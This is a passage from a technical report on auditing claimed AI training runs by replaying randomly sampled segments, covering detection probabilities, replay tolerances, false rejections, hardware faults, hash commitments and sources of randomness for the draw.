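With only 45 runs per combination, chance can easily move a pass rate of 35 percent by seven points in either direction. At a fabricated share of 10 percent, two of the three networks have pass rates well within that range, at 31 and 38 percent. In the 30 percent row, the difference between 2 and 4 percent is one run.

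The image network is the exception. With a tenth of its training fabricated, it passed 22 times, against a limit of about 16. The exact formula makes the gap wider. The image network trained for only 83 segments, so drawing without replacement noticeably lowers the chance that all ten draws miss the fabricated part, to 30 percent. At that rate, all ten would miss in 13 or 14 runs on average, but they missed in 21. If the draws were independent from run to run, a result at least this far above the average would occur in about one in a hundred experiments. However, Nguyen and colleagues measured nine combinations, so there were several chances for one to stand out.

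The remaining pass, on the partly genuine segment, is more of a concern because it breaks the assumption that replay recognises every fabricated segment. The segment's mismatch was 0.58 instead of 1, which is below the tolerance of 0.65. An inspector who expects such cases needs more draws than the table gives. An honest segment can also fail, and Su and colleagues use the same exact formula to calculate how often that would cause an honest run to be rejected.

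The experiment tests the urn model fairly, but its fabricated segments were easy for replay to detect. The recorded weights in a wholly fabricated segment did not move at all, which gives a mismatch of 1, and no tolerance was above 0.84. Nguyen and colleagues did not try larger samples, but they calculated that 29 draws would catch at least 95 percent of runs with a tenth of the segments fabricated, and would take one to four seconds of computing for networks of this size. For the image network, 25 draws would be enough, according to Wendelberger's table for a population of 83. Ten draws would catch a single tampered segment between 1.5 and 12 percent of the time, depending on how many segments the run had, and 1 percent of the time in the trillion-parameter run.

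### What a clean audit means

Suppose the inspector replays 29 of the 1,000 segments and all of them match. This result does not make it 95 percent certain that the run is honest, and reporting that it does could be a serious mistake.

The 95 percent is the audit's minimum probability of finding at least one fabricated segment if the trainer fabricated 100 or more. It does not measure how likely the run is to be free of fabrication. After a clean sample, the inspector can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the segments are good, as Los Alamos does about the items in its stores. That statement still allows for up to 99 fabricated segments. *Attribute Sampling Plans* likewise notes that when an inspector examines only a sample of factory goods, there is always some chance that the rest contains defects.

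The same 29 clean replays are weaker evidence against smaller fabrications. If 50 segments were false, the replays would have caught at least one of them 78 percent of the time. The probability falls to 26 percent for ten false segments and 2.9 percent for one, so the audit provides almost no evidence against a single false segment.

The sample-size table can also be read in reverse, because D and n are interchangeable in the exact formula. With 95 percent probability, 57 draws catch at least one of 50 fabricated segments, so 50 draws catch at least one of 57. An inspector who has replayed 50 segments and found no fabrication can therefore rule out 57 or more fabricated segments at that confidence level. After 100 clean replays the limit falls to 29 segments, and after only ten it is 258, more than a quarter of the run. An inspector who later wants a lower limit can draw more segments at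 random from the same record and add them to the total.

To say how likely the run is to be honest, the inspector needs one more ingredient, which is how likely it was before the audit. Imagine 1,000 trainers, of whom 900 are honest and 100 have each fabricated 100 segments. The inspector replays 29 segments from each. All 900 honest trainers pass, if honest segments never fail. The exact miss probability is 4.5 percent, so four or five of the cheaters pass as well. Among trainers with a clean audit, the honest share is

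900 / (900 + 4.5) = 99.5 percent

Now suppose the inspector had good reason for suspicion, and only 100 of the 1,000 trainers are honest. About 40 of the 900 cheaters pass. A trainer who passes the audit now has only a 71 percent chance of being honest, even though the inspector's plan and its detection probability are the same.

In general, if p is the probability of honesty before the audit, then after a clean result it is

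p / (p + (1 − p) × β)

The answer also depends on what a cheater would have done:

| Probability of honesty before the audit | After 29 clean replays, if cheaters fabricate 100 segments | After 29 clean replays, if cheaters fabricate one segment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 10.3% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 50.7% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90.3% |

The middle row helps explain why the mistake is so common. For an inspector who starts out with no idea either way, the probability of honesty after a clean audit is close to the detection probability. The last column is the most worrying because 29 clean replays leave the inspector almost as suspicious as before of a trainer who would fabricate only one segment.

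A trainer who knows the inspector will replay 29 segments also has a reason to keep any fabrication small, so the inspector shouldn't assume that 100 fabricated segments is typical just because the audit was designed to detect that many. Xia and colleagues noted that a successful audit shows that the replayed segments agree with the sealed record, but not how much computing the provider spent or how good the final model is. A careful inspector would write something like: "We replayed 29 segments, chosen at random from 1,000 after the record was fixed, and all of them matched. If 100 or more had been fabricated, we would have had at least a 95 percent chance of finding one. We cannot rule out smaller fabrications."

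## Allowing for replays that give the wrong verdict

The sample sizes above hold only if a replay always gives the right verdict. A fabricated segment sometimes passes and an honest one sometimes fails, so the inspector must correct the plan for both errors. Let q be the chance that a fabricated segment fails if the inspector draws it, and let a be the false rejection rate, the share of honest segments that fail. A looser tolerance lowers a but can also lower q.

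### Why honest replays differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

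A training chip computes many gradient entries by adding contributions from separate groups of processing units, often in the order they finish. That order varies between runs, which can change how the sum is rounded. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese developer's language models, places the problem mainly in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Different types of chip also divide the sums differently. Each step starts from the slightly different weights that the last one left, so the gap between the replay and the original run can widen over the 200 steps of a segment.

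### Measuring honest differences

Both SciCheck and OVIG set the tolerance by experiment. SciCheck's inspector trains a reference model under the declared settings, replays segments of that run, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest mismatch. On the image network, some graphics processor operations do not repeat exactly, and Nguyen and colleagues got tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the reference run. A segment in which the recorded weights never changed scores 1, so a check with a tolerance of 0.84 can detect little that is subtler than that.

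For OVIG, Su and colleagues replay a few early segments honestly on several types of chip and record the largest difference for each gradient entry. They take 23 percentiles of these differences, from the smallest to the largest, and multiply each by three to set the limits. A segment fails if its differences exceed the limit at any percentile. They preferred this to a single distance because a total can hide a deviation confined to a few entries. Honest differences are largest early in training, so later honest segments rarely exceed the limits, but the limits are also looser than necessary for most of the run.

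Calibration takes compute too. Replaying five segments of the trillion-parameter run on each of ten chip types would take 50 replays, more than the 29 replays in an audit that tests for a fabricated share of 10 percent.

### Fabricated segments that pass

If replay recognises a fabricated segment with probability q, each draw exposes the fabrication with probability qf instead of f. The simple formula becomes

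n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − qf)

When f is 10 percent, the inspector needs 29 draws for 95 percent detection if q is 1, 32 if q is 0.9, 59 if q is 0.5 and 299 if q is 0.1. Halving q has about the same effect as halving the fabricated share.

When the trainer fabricated very few segments, a low q also limits the detection probability of any audit. An inspector who replays the entire run misses all D fabricated segments with probability (1 − q)ᴰ. If D is 1 and q is 0.5, replaying all 1,000 segments finds the fabrication only half the time.

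An inspector can estimate q by running the comparison on segments known to be false. OVIG's test of skimped batches had no misses in 200 altered segments, which is consistent with a true miss rate of up to 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate the inspector needs only 29 draws, so the correction doesn't change the number of draws for this kind of skimping.

Partly genuine segments are harder to catch. The one that SciCheck let through was missing 15 of its 50 steps and had a mismatch of 0.58, against a tolerance of 0.65. Weights wander during training rather than moving in a straight line, which would have given a mismatch of 15/50, or 0.30. If each step went in an unrelated direction, distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the mismatch would be √0.30, or 0.55, which is close to the measured value. On that estimate, to catch a segment with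 a tenth of its steps missing, an inspector needs a tolerance below about 0.3.

Longer segments can make a tolerance less effective, because honest differences have more time to build up. Su and colleagues compared two tests on three models. One limited the straight-line distance between the replayed and recorded weights, and the other was their own gradient comparison. For each test they made the tampering as strong as the tolerance allowed and counted how many of 100 chosen answers it changed. These are the results for the weight-distance test:

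| Steps per segment | BERT-large (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 200 | 10% | 19% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

With the gradient comparison, the figure was zero for every model at every length. The illustrative run has segments of 200 steps, so an inspector who relied on weight distance could miss consequential tampering even after sampling the tampered segment. Su and colleagues recommend the longest segments that keep both false rejections and the strongest undetected tampering below agreed limits, because longer segments need less storage. The zeros come from tests of one family of tampering on small models, so the inspector should repeat the test on the declared model before relying on them.

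### False records that replay cannot expose

If q is zero, 1 − qf equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, so no number of draws is enough. This could happen in practice, because researchers have published false records that pass early proof-of-learning checks. Nguyen and colleagues did not test SciCheck against records designed to pass replay.

Baker and colleagues deal with this by separating two properties, following Choi and colleagues. A record is faithful if running the declared program really does produce the recorded results. It is unique if nobody could feasibly have produced such a record without doing the declared training. Replay tests whether a record is faithful. For uniqueness, Baker and colleagues propose further constraints on what the inspector will accept:

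- The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a verifiably random source.
- An account of all the trainer's computing must leave too little spare compute to produce a false record.
- Gradients, other intermediate results, and any values that monitoring devices logged during the run must also be reproducible.
- The trainer must have produced certain values within set time intervals or in a set order.
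- The record must look like ordinary training. For example, the weights should move without abrupt jumps, the model should show signs of having memorised the data it saw most recently, and its performance should improve along the usual curve.
- The code must have the structure of gradient descent.

Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which of these constraints would be enough. They call the approach heuristic, note that experiments on it have been limited, and allow that there may be attacks nobody has thought of. They consider random data order a powerful defence, but it does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. The inspector should therefore treat the calculated detection probability as conditional on these other checks, and say so in the audit report.

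### Honest segments that fail

A false rejection rate that looks negligible for one segment can be serious for a whole audit. If any failure counts against the trainer, the chance of flagging an honest run is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.1 percent and 299 draws, the chance of flagging an honest trainer is 26 percent. If the earlier example of 900 honest trainers and 100 cheats is changed so that each cheat has fabricated 1 percent of the segments, the audit flags about 96 cheats and 233 honest trainers. Seven in ten of the flagged trainers are therefore honest.

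Su and colleagues measured false rejection in several settings. The table shows what their rates would mean for a whole audit if failures were independent:

| False rejection rate per segment | Where the rate comes from | Honest runs flagged, 29 draws | Honest runs flagged, 299 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055% | OVIG, average when reusing a tolerance in new settings | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 2.9% | 26% |
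| 0.433% | OVIG, worst case for single steps, without the threefold margin | 12% | 73% |
| 1.1% | OVIG, worst case when reusing a tolerance in new settings | 27% | 96% |

The 1.1 percent came from a tolerance calibrated on mathematics problems and then applied to training on general instructions. Applying a tolerance calibrated on general instructions to mathematics caused no false rejections, and neither did reusing a tolerance across three types of graphics processor. Calibrating on the declared task and adding the threefold margin produced no false rejections in the tests with deliberately altered segments. Calibrating on the declared data therefore seems more important than covering every chip, at least for models of this size. In their financial calculations, Su and colleagues assume that an audit rejects an honest provider 0.5 percent of the time. That is cautious for a freshly calibrated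 tolerance, but at the average rate for reused tolerances, an audit with 25 draws would reject an honest provider 1.4 percent of the time.

In SciCheck, the replays wrongly rejected about 3 percent of 135 honest runs of the image network and none of the honest runs of the other two networks. The statistical screen raised the image network's total to 4.4 percent. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the reference model in two further experiments on mid-sized networks, the false rejections by replay disappeared. The weakness therefore seems to be the use of a single reference run, and they suggest calibrating on several.

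### Repeating a replay or forgiving a failure

Replaying the same segment again takes less compute than any other response to a failure. If an honest segment fails 0.1 percent of the time for reasons that change with every replay, it fails twice in a row one time in a million. An audit of 299 draws that requires two failures of the same segment would then flag 0.03 percent of honest runs and need less than one extra replay on average. Requiring two failures also lowers q. If a replay exposes a fabricated segment half the time, two replays in a row do so a quarter of the time, and for f = 10 percent the inspector needs 119 draws instead of 59.

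*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes rerunning each sampled task several times and comparing the median mismatch with the tolerance. The paper deals with chains of AI tasks whose output varies from run to run. With three replays, the median exceeds the tolerance only if at least two of them do. This lowers an a of 0.1 percent to 0.0003 percent and raises a q of 90 percent to 97 percent, but it triples the audit's compute. Neither method helps when the fault is in the record, such as an error by one of the trainer's chips, because every accurate replay will then fail.

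The inspector can also set an acceptance number, as inspectors of factory goods do, and allow one failed segment. To see why this might be reasonable, compare an honest run with one in which 1 percent of the segments are fabricated, and suppose that a is 0.1 percent, q is 1 and the inspector makes 299 draws:

| Failed segments | Honest run | Run with 1% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 4% |
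| 1 | 22% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 20% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 64% |

A single failure is more common in the honest run than in the fabricated one, but two failures are about six times as common in the fabricated run.

Allowing one failure means that the audit misses a cheat when the sample contains either no fabricated segments or exactly one:

β = (1 − f)ⁿ + n × f × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

At f = 1 percent, 95 percent detection now takes 473 draws instead of 299, or 393 instead of 258 in a run of only 1,000 segments. With 473 draws, the share of honest runs flagged falls from 26 to 8 percent. The rule works better against larger fabrications. At f = 10 percent, 95 percent detection takes 46 draws instead of 29, and the share of honest runs flagged falls from 2.9 to 0.1 percent.

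But under the rule, a trainer who fabricated exactly one segment always passes, and one fabricated segment could be enough to change a model's behaviour. It also makes little sense to excuse a segment whose mismatch is close to 1 just because no other segment failed. It is safer to use an acceptance number only for marginal failures that an investigation has not explained.

### Training that repeats exactly

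If training is bit-for-bit deterministic, the tolerance can be zero. Replays of honestly reported segments then match exactly, apart from hardware faults, and any change that alters even one recorded bit makes the segment fail. Replay could then catch a single undeclared document among 100 million tokens.

The slowdown from such training depends mostly on how the software adds up gradients. *DASH* (2026) reports that making the chip perform additions in a fixed order reduced the speed of the backward pass of attention by up to 37.9 percent. Attention is the operation that lets a language model relate each word to the others. Better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. The more recent *FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) rounds every contribution to a common grid, fixed in advance, and adds the results as whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so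 the order no longer matters. With this method, a full training step of a one-billion-parameter model took within 0.5 percent of the time it took with ordinary software, and three runs of 2,000 steps ended with identical weights.

Achanta used a single graphics processor, but there is also evidence from large-scale training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes deterministic software for all of training, with "minimal performance overhead". Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic infrastructure. The slowdown is therefore no longer a strong argument against exact training.

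The inspector's hardware is a bigger obstacle. AMD's user guide *Determinism and reproducibility* says that full determinism generally requires the same number of processors, the same division of work and the same software versions. An inspector with a small trusted cluster cannot easily copy the layout of a run on 14,700 chips. The trainer could instead log how the original chips rounded, so that other chips can round the same way. Su and colleagues calculate that this approach adds 4.75 times as much compute as OVIG does, and that its evidence takes up about 1,150 times as much space.

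Exact comparison also exposes every hardware fault in the original run. Sometimes a chip produces a wrong number without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that such corruption caused 1.4 percent of the unexpected processor interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3, and that Google reported cases every week or two while training Gemini. Baker and colleagues cite memory error rates of up to one or thirty per billion hours of a device's operation, which would mean at most about one memory error in the 35 million chip-hours of the illustrative run. Those rates don't cover errors in a processor's calculations. If the run lasted 100 days and one corruption a week went uncorrected, about 14 of the 1,000 segments would contain an honest error. An exact audit with 29 draws would then flag the run about a third of the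 time.

### After a failed replay

A failed replay doesn't show why the replay and the record disagree. Honest trainers will stop cooperating if inspectors treat every mismatch as cheating, but if inspectors accept every explanation, a cheat can blame the hardware. The two sides therefore need to agree on a procedure for handling mismatches before the audit.

The inspector can first confirm that the replay used the right data, settings and software, then repeat the replay on other chips. If the segment now passes, the problem was probably in the first replay. If the replays agree with one another but not with the record, the record is wrong, and the trainer has to explain why.

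For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly forceful responses. The mildest is a request for clarification, which some arms control treaties handle through standing commissions. Next comes a focused investigation, in which the inspector samples the suspicious part of the run more heavily than would be practical for a whole run. The burden of such investigations also gives the trainer a reason to keep accurate records. If the finding is still unresolved, the two sides can let the tests reveal more than a pass or fail, and eventually let people examine the trainer's code, though this reduces confidentiality. In extreme cases, the inspector could demand that the trainer switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a trainer can't build up a serious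 violation from several ambiguous ones.

Evidence from the training run can help distinguish a fault from cheating. An isolated mismatch is easier to attribute to a fault than a series of mismatches in neighbouring segments, although tampering can be isolated too. The trainer can identify the chips that ran the segment so that the inspector can test them. A chip that passes may still be faulty, because some faults come and go with temperature, workload or power supply, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

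Trainers can also catch many faults as they happen. The same paper proposes a detector for suspicious weight updates and finds that recomputing the latest step can largely undo the harm. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested alarms of this kind on two small language models. The alarms caught 71 percent of injected faults in one model and 63 percent in the other, and went off once in 1,628 fault-free steps. At that rate, the 200,000 steps of the illustrative run would produce about 120 false alarms, each requiring roughly one repeated step. The alarms missed more than half of the smallest faults, which an exact replay would still flag.

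The inspector could compare a failed segment with a log of alarms and repeated steps. The log is credible only if the trainer committed to it before learning which segments the inspector would replay. Otherwise, the trainer could write an entry to explain the failure.

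## Fixing the training record before the segments are drawn

The sampling formulas treat the fabricated segments as fixed and the draw as random. If the trainer can foresee the draw, it can confine fabrication to segments that the inspector will not replay, and the detection probability falls to zero for any sample size. Even a partial leak lowers the probability. If the trainer knows 20 of the inspector's 29 draws in advance and places 100 fabricated segments elsewhere in the run, the other nine draws have only a 62 percent chance of finding one, compared with 95 percent if the trainer knew none of the draws.

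Editing the record after the draw does the same damage, because the trainer then needs honest results for only the 29 drawn segments, or 2.9 percent of the training. So the inspector needs a record that the trainer can no longer change, and a draw that nobody could have known when the trainer fixed the record.

### The order of the steps

A sound audit runs in this order:

1. The trainer declares the code, settings, initial weights, data order and random seeds. Both sides agree on the number of draws, the tolerance and the source of randomness.
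2. The trainer runs the training and saves the checkpoints.
3. The trainer commits to the checkpoints and to the finished model.
4. A source outside the trainer's control produces a random value.
5. The inspector uses that value to draw the segments.
6. The trainer opens the drawn segments by handing over their checkpoints and data, and the inspector checks these against the commitment.
7. The inspector replays the segments.

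In OVIG, the model's owner publishes the tolerance and the segment length along with the task, before the provider starts work. Xia and colleagues also register the number of draws and the selection rule before training. Their auditor acknowledges the commitment when it arrives, and the draw can use only randomness published after that moment.

Step 6 needs a strict rule for missing files. If the inspector draws a substitute whenever the trainer reports a lost checkpoint, the trainer can keep any segment out of the audit by reporting its checkpoint lost. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design in which the trainer proves cryptographically that sampled steps are correct without showing them to the inspector. In that design, if the trainer cannot open a sampled item, the inspector rejects the run instead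 of drawing again.

This can penalize an honest trainer whose disk fails. Losing one checkpoint makes both segments that share it impossible to verify, and a sample of 29 segments has a 5.7 percent chance of including at least one of them. The trainer therefore needs backups. If the training repeats exactly, the trainer can also regenerate the lost checkpoint from the previous one.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

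A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The trainer can therefore commit to a 15 TB checkpoint by publishing its 32-byte hash.

A Merkle tree does this for many files at once. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) describes it as a binary tree in which each node is the hash of its two children joined together. Take a short run with eight checkpoints, numbered 0 to 7, and write H for the hash function. The trainer hashes each checkpoint to get h₀ to h₇, then combines the hashes in pairs:

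- h₀₁ = H(h₀, h₁), and likewise h₂₃, h₄₅ and h₆₇
- h₀₁₂₃ = H(h₀₁, h₂₃) and h₄₅₆₇ = H(h₄₅, h₆₇)
- root = H(h₀₁₂₃, h₄₅₆₇)

The trainer publishes only the root. Suppose the inspector later draws the segment between checkpoints 5 and 6. The trainer hands over checkpoint 5 with the hashes h₄, h₆₇ and h₀₁₂₃. The inspector hashes the checkpoint to get h₅, combines it with h₄ to get h₄₅, combines that with h₆₇ to get h₄₅₆₇, and combines that with h₀₁₂₃ to get the root. If the result matches the published root, checkpoint 5 is the one the trainer committed to. To verify checkpoint 6, the inspector needs h₇, h₄₅ and h₀₁₂₃.

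*Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives the number of extra hashes as log₂(n) for n items, so each of the 1,001 checkpoints of the trillion-parameter run needs ten, or 320 bytes. With so few checkpoints, the trainer could instead publish all the hashes, which total 32 KB. The tree is more useful for the training data. For 20 billion documents, a full list of hashes takes up 640 GB, but proving that one document belongs to the set takes 35 hashes, about a kilobyte.

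Su and colleagues hash each item together with its position, so the trainer cannot later present a checkpoint as coming from a different point in the run. Xia and colleagues add a random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it. Without a salt, an outsider who suspected a particular learning rate could hash that guess and check whether the result matched the commitment.

The use of Merkle trees to support spot-checks predates the AI problem. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) credits Du and colleagues with such a scheme for catching cheats in grid computing, where many machines split a large calculation.

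A matching hash proves only that the trainer has not changed the file since the commitment. The trainer could have committed to a false record, so the inspector still has to replay the segment. The tolerance applies only when the inspector compares the replayed end state with the recorded one. An honest replay may differ from the record in its last digits and so have a completely different hash, so the trainer has to hand over the recorded end state itself.

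### One unbroken chain

The commitment must also cover the joins between segments. If the trainer commits to each segment as a separate pair of start and end states, the record has 2,000 states and 999 joins, and the end of one segment might differ from the start of the next. The weights would then have changed with no training to account for it, yet both segments would replay correctly. Comparing neighbouring segments within the sample would not help much, because 29 draws include both sides of a particular join only 0.08 percent of the time.

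In OVIG, adjacent segments share a state, so the end of one can't differ from the start of the next. For example, segment 417 ends at the same entry in the committed list where segment 418 begins. Nguyen and colleagues commit to starts and ends separately, so SciCheck still has to compare each segment's end with the next segment's start. The comparison uses only the hashes, so it works even after the trainer has deleted the checkpoints.

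The first and last states in the chain matter as much as the joins between segments. A false starting model can hide earlier training, and if the last state is not the submitted model, even a flawless audit may have examined the training of a different model. OVIG checks both states before the segments are drawn. In fine-tuning, the provider often trains only a small part of the model, so OVIG also requires the rest to remain unchanged. The inspector should also check the optimizer's starting state, because its running averages influence the first updates.

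In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) apply the same rule to every step. Recording the full state that often would take too long, so their software multiplies the weights by fixed matrices to get a much smaller set of numbers, then hashes those. The hash after each step must match the hash before the next one. In a test on a model with two billion parameters, their whole system, including the hashing, made training at most 19 percent slower.

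### Where the randomness comes from

A public beacon publishes a fresh random value at regular intervals. Xia and colleagues chose drand, whose operators produce each value jointly, so predicting one would require a set number of them to collude. Their auditor uses the earliest value published after the acknowledgement. Fixing that rule in advance prevents the trainer from picking whichever value suits it.

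The hash of a later block in a blockchain can serve the same purpose. A blockchain is a public ledger that grows one block at a time, and nobody knows a block's hash until someone has assembled it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the next block after the commitment, and Su and colleagues allow either a later block or a beacon. However, whoever assembles a block sees its hash first and may be able to discard the block. Discarding it usually means losing a fee, which might not deter a party with a $71 million training run at stake.

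Two parties who trust no outside service can generate random bits together using a coin-flipping protocol. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses such a protocol to fill in unpredictable fields in network traffic, and it would work equally well for drawing segments. Each side picks a random string of bits and commits to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their strings and combine them by writing 1 wherever the bits differ and 0 wherever they agree. If the trainer picked 1011 and the inspector picked 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picked at random. Without the commitments, the side that revealed its string second could choose it to produce any result it wanted.

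Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues let the inspector alone supply the randomness. The inspector commits to a secret seed before training starts and reveals it only after signing the final entry of the record. This prevents the trainer from predicting which segments will be drawn and the inspector from changing the draw after seeing the record.

| Source | Who could spoil it | What the rules should require |
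|---|---|---|
| Public beacon | Enough of its operators acting together | The first value after the commitment, under a rule fixed in advance |
| Later block hash | Someone who can discard a block | A block that the rules identify in advance |
| Coin flip | The side that reveals last, by refusing | Both sides reveal only after the record is final, and a refusal counts against the side that refuses |
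| Inspector's sealed seed | Anyone who steals or leaks the seed | The inspector commits before training and opens the seed after the record is final |

If the draw were computed from the trainer's own commitment, anyone could repeat the calculation, but the trainer could also do it before submitting anything. Because the commitment is a hash, any change to the record, however trivial, gives a new commitment and a new draw. The trainer could therefore keep changing the record until it found a draw that missed every fabricated segment. If each draw misses with probability β, this takes 1/β attempts on average. For 29 draws and 100 fabricated segments, β is 4.5 percent, so the average is 22 attempts, and 100 attempts succeed 99 percent of the time. Drawing more segments is a poor defence, because each attempt takes so little computation that the trainer can try millions of commitments.

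If the public random value is released only after the trainer submits its commitment, the trainer can't test in advance which segments that commitment would select. OVIG computes its seed by hashing the commitments together with this later value, so different runs get different draws even if they share the same random value.

The trainer must also commit only once per run. If it could withdraw a record after an unfavourable draw and submit a second, the miss probability would rise from 4.5 to 8.8 percent. SciCheck allows repeated attempts at training a model, but its ledger keeps every attempt and its verdict, so the inspector can see how many there were.

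Liu and Sharma compute their draws from a hash of the run's own records and a number used only once. The software that makes the draws runs alongside the training program, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify it. How unpredictable their draws are therefore depends on how secure that software is. With a beacon, the trainer cannot predict the draw even if it controls every machine in the data centre.

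Researchers have tested public randomness less than they have tested replay. Xia and colleagues' prototype generated its random numbers locally after sealing the record, and SciCheck's experiments chose the segments at the start of each run. Neither shortcut affects results when the simulated cheating doesn't depend on the draw, but a real audit could not use them.

### Committing in stages

If the trainer commits only once, at the end of training, it has to keep every checkpoint until the draw, which takes about 15,000 TB in the illustrative run. SciCheck has the trainer commit after each epoch (one pass through the training data). The inspector then draws from that epoch's segments, and the trainer keeps the drawn segments and deletes the rest.

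If the total number of draws is fixed and the inspector reveals them as training proceeds, the trainer can count them. Suppose the illustrative run has 20 stages of 50 segments and the inspector makes 29 draws in all. In 22 percent of audits, all 29 fall in the first 19 stages, so the trainer knows before the last stage begins that nobody will check it. With only ten draws, as in SciCheck, this happens in 60 percent of audits. By waiting to see whether it happens, the trainer can avoid the usual odds of detection and fabricate the last stage only when there is no risk.

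Even before the draws run out, the number already made reveals how many are left. If 20 of the 29 fall in the first half of the run, only nine remain for the other 500 segments. Fifty fabricated segments in the second half would then escape detection 38 percent of the time instead of 22 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding on each segment independently, with the same probability p, so that the draws in one epoch reveal nothing about later ones. The number of replays then varies from audit to audit, with a standard deviation of

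√(K × p × (1 − p))

For 95 percent detection in a run of 1,000 segments, this gives:

| Fabricated segments | p | Average number of draws | Standard deviation | Range in about 95% of audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29.5 | 5.4 | 20–40 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58 | 7.4 | 44–73 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 259 | 13.9 | 232–286 |

The number of replays varies most, relative to the expected number, in small audits. An inspector who expects about 30 replays should have the compute for at least 40. Capping the number would bring back the original problem, because a trainer who saw the cap reached would know that no more segments would be checked. The inspector should also report the actual number drawn, because it affects how strong the evidence from a clean result is. Twenty draws have an 88 percent chance of including at least one of 100 fabricated segments, and 40 draws have a 98.6 percent chance.

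Drawing a fixed number of segments from every stage also works. If the run has 40 stages of 25 segments and the inspector draws one segment from each stage, there are always 40 replays. The chance of missing 100 fabricated segments is at most 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 percent, however the trainer distributes them. Seeing the draws from earlier stages doesn't help the trainer, because a segment will still be drawn from each later stage.

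Each stage needs its own randomness. In the staged version of their design, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have the inspector commit to a separate seed before each stage. The inspector reveals the seed after the trainer has fixed that stage's record but before the trainer deletes anything. A randomness beacon would also work if the rule for using its output is fixed in advance. The last state of one stage must be the first state of the next, or the chain of states breaks between them.

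If the trainer deletes checkpoints to save storage, an inspector will not have the checkpoints needed to draw more segments after the run or to examine the neighbours of a failed segment. If training repeats exactly, the trainer can keep occasional checkpoints and regenerate the others from them. Otherwise, the trainer should not delete any until the inspector has replayed the drawn segments and resolved any failures.

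### Committing to data and settings before training

A commitment made after training prevents later edits, but the trainer may already have chosen the declared data and settings to suit the result. Shavit therefore suggested that the trainer commit to them at the start of training. In his scheme, the chips' firmware logs a hash of this commitment, which proves that it predates any weights logged later. The trainer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it cannot pick data to explain them.

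Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues combine the hashes of the model's specification, the data set and the initial weights into a single public commitment. The inspector then names random items from the data set, and the trainer must carry out one full training step on them and prove the result. This shows that the declared procedure runs on the trainer's machines, but it does not cover later steps, which need their own checks.

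Committing to settings early is hard because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, scientists usually don't know the final settings until they have tried some. SciCheck lets them experiment freely and requires a full specification only before the run they want verified. Few developers could afford to do a frontier run twice, so the rules for a run of that size would have to allow changes during training. The trainer could commit to each change before the first step it affects.

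Reinforcement learning is harder to handle because much of the data is created during training. The model produces answers or actions, a reward rule scores them, and the scored outputs become the data for the next updates. Shavit acknowledged that it isn't obvious how to commit to this data in advance.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the rule that generates the data. The trainer fixes the random seeds and sampling settings in advance, so each output follows from the current weights and a known seed, which makes it possible to check that the model would have produced the stored outputs. The trainer must also commit to the reward. A simple rule, such as whether a program passes its tests, can go in the specification, but a trained reward model needs a verified training record of its own. They recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where simple rules are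 enough, but they list the whole extension as an open problem.

### Hashing traffic as it passes

Every hash in an ordinary training record comes from the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a trainer could in principle commit to a consistent record of computation that never took place, so several proposals from 2026 add an independent witness, such as a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. If the tap hashes that traffic as it passes and sends the hashes to the inspector, the trainer is committed to the data before it knows what the inspector will ask about.

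Cankaya and colleagues propose placing taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The inspector receives only hashes of the data, which stays with the trainer. A passive glass splitter gives the trainer a copy of everything the taps send, so the trainer can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. When the inspector later challenges a hash, the trainer must send the matching data to a secure facility for examination.

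*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a wider inspection system built around such taps. The taps record everything, and the inspector later challenges random samples. If the data is missing or doesn't match its hash, the trainer fails the challenge. If the data matches but rerunning the computation gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause may be technical. The inspector can also re-examine old traffic with newer software, so a trainer who cheats would have to anticipate future tests.

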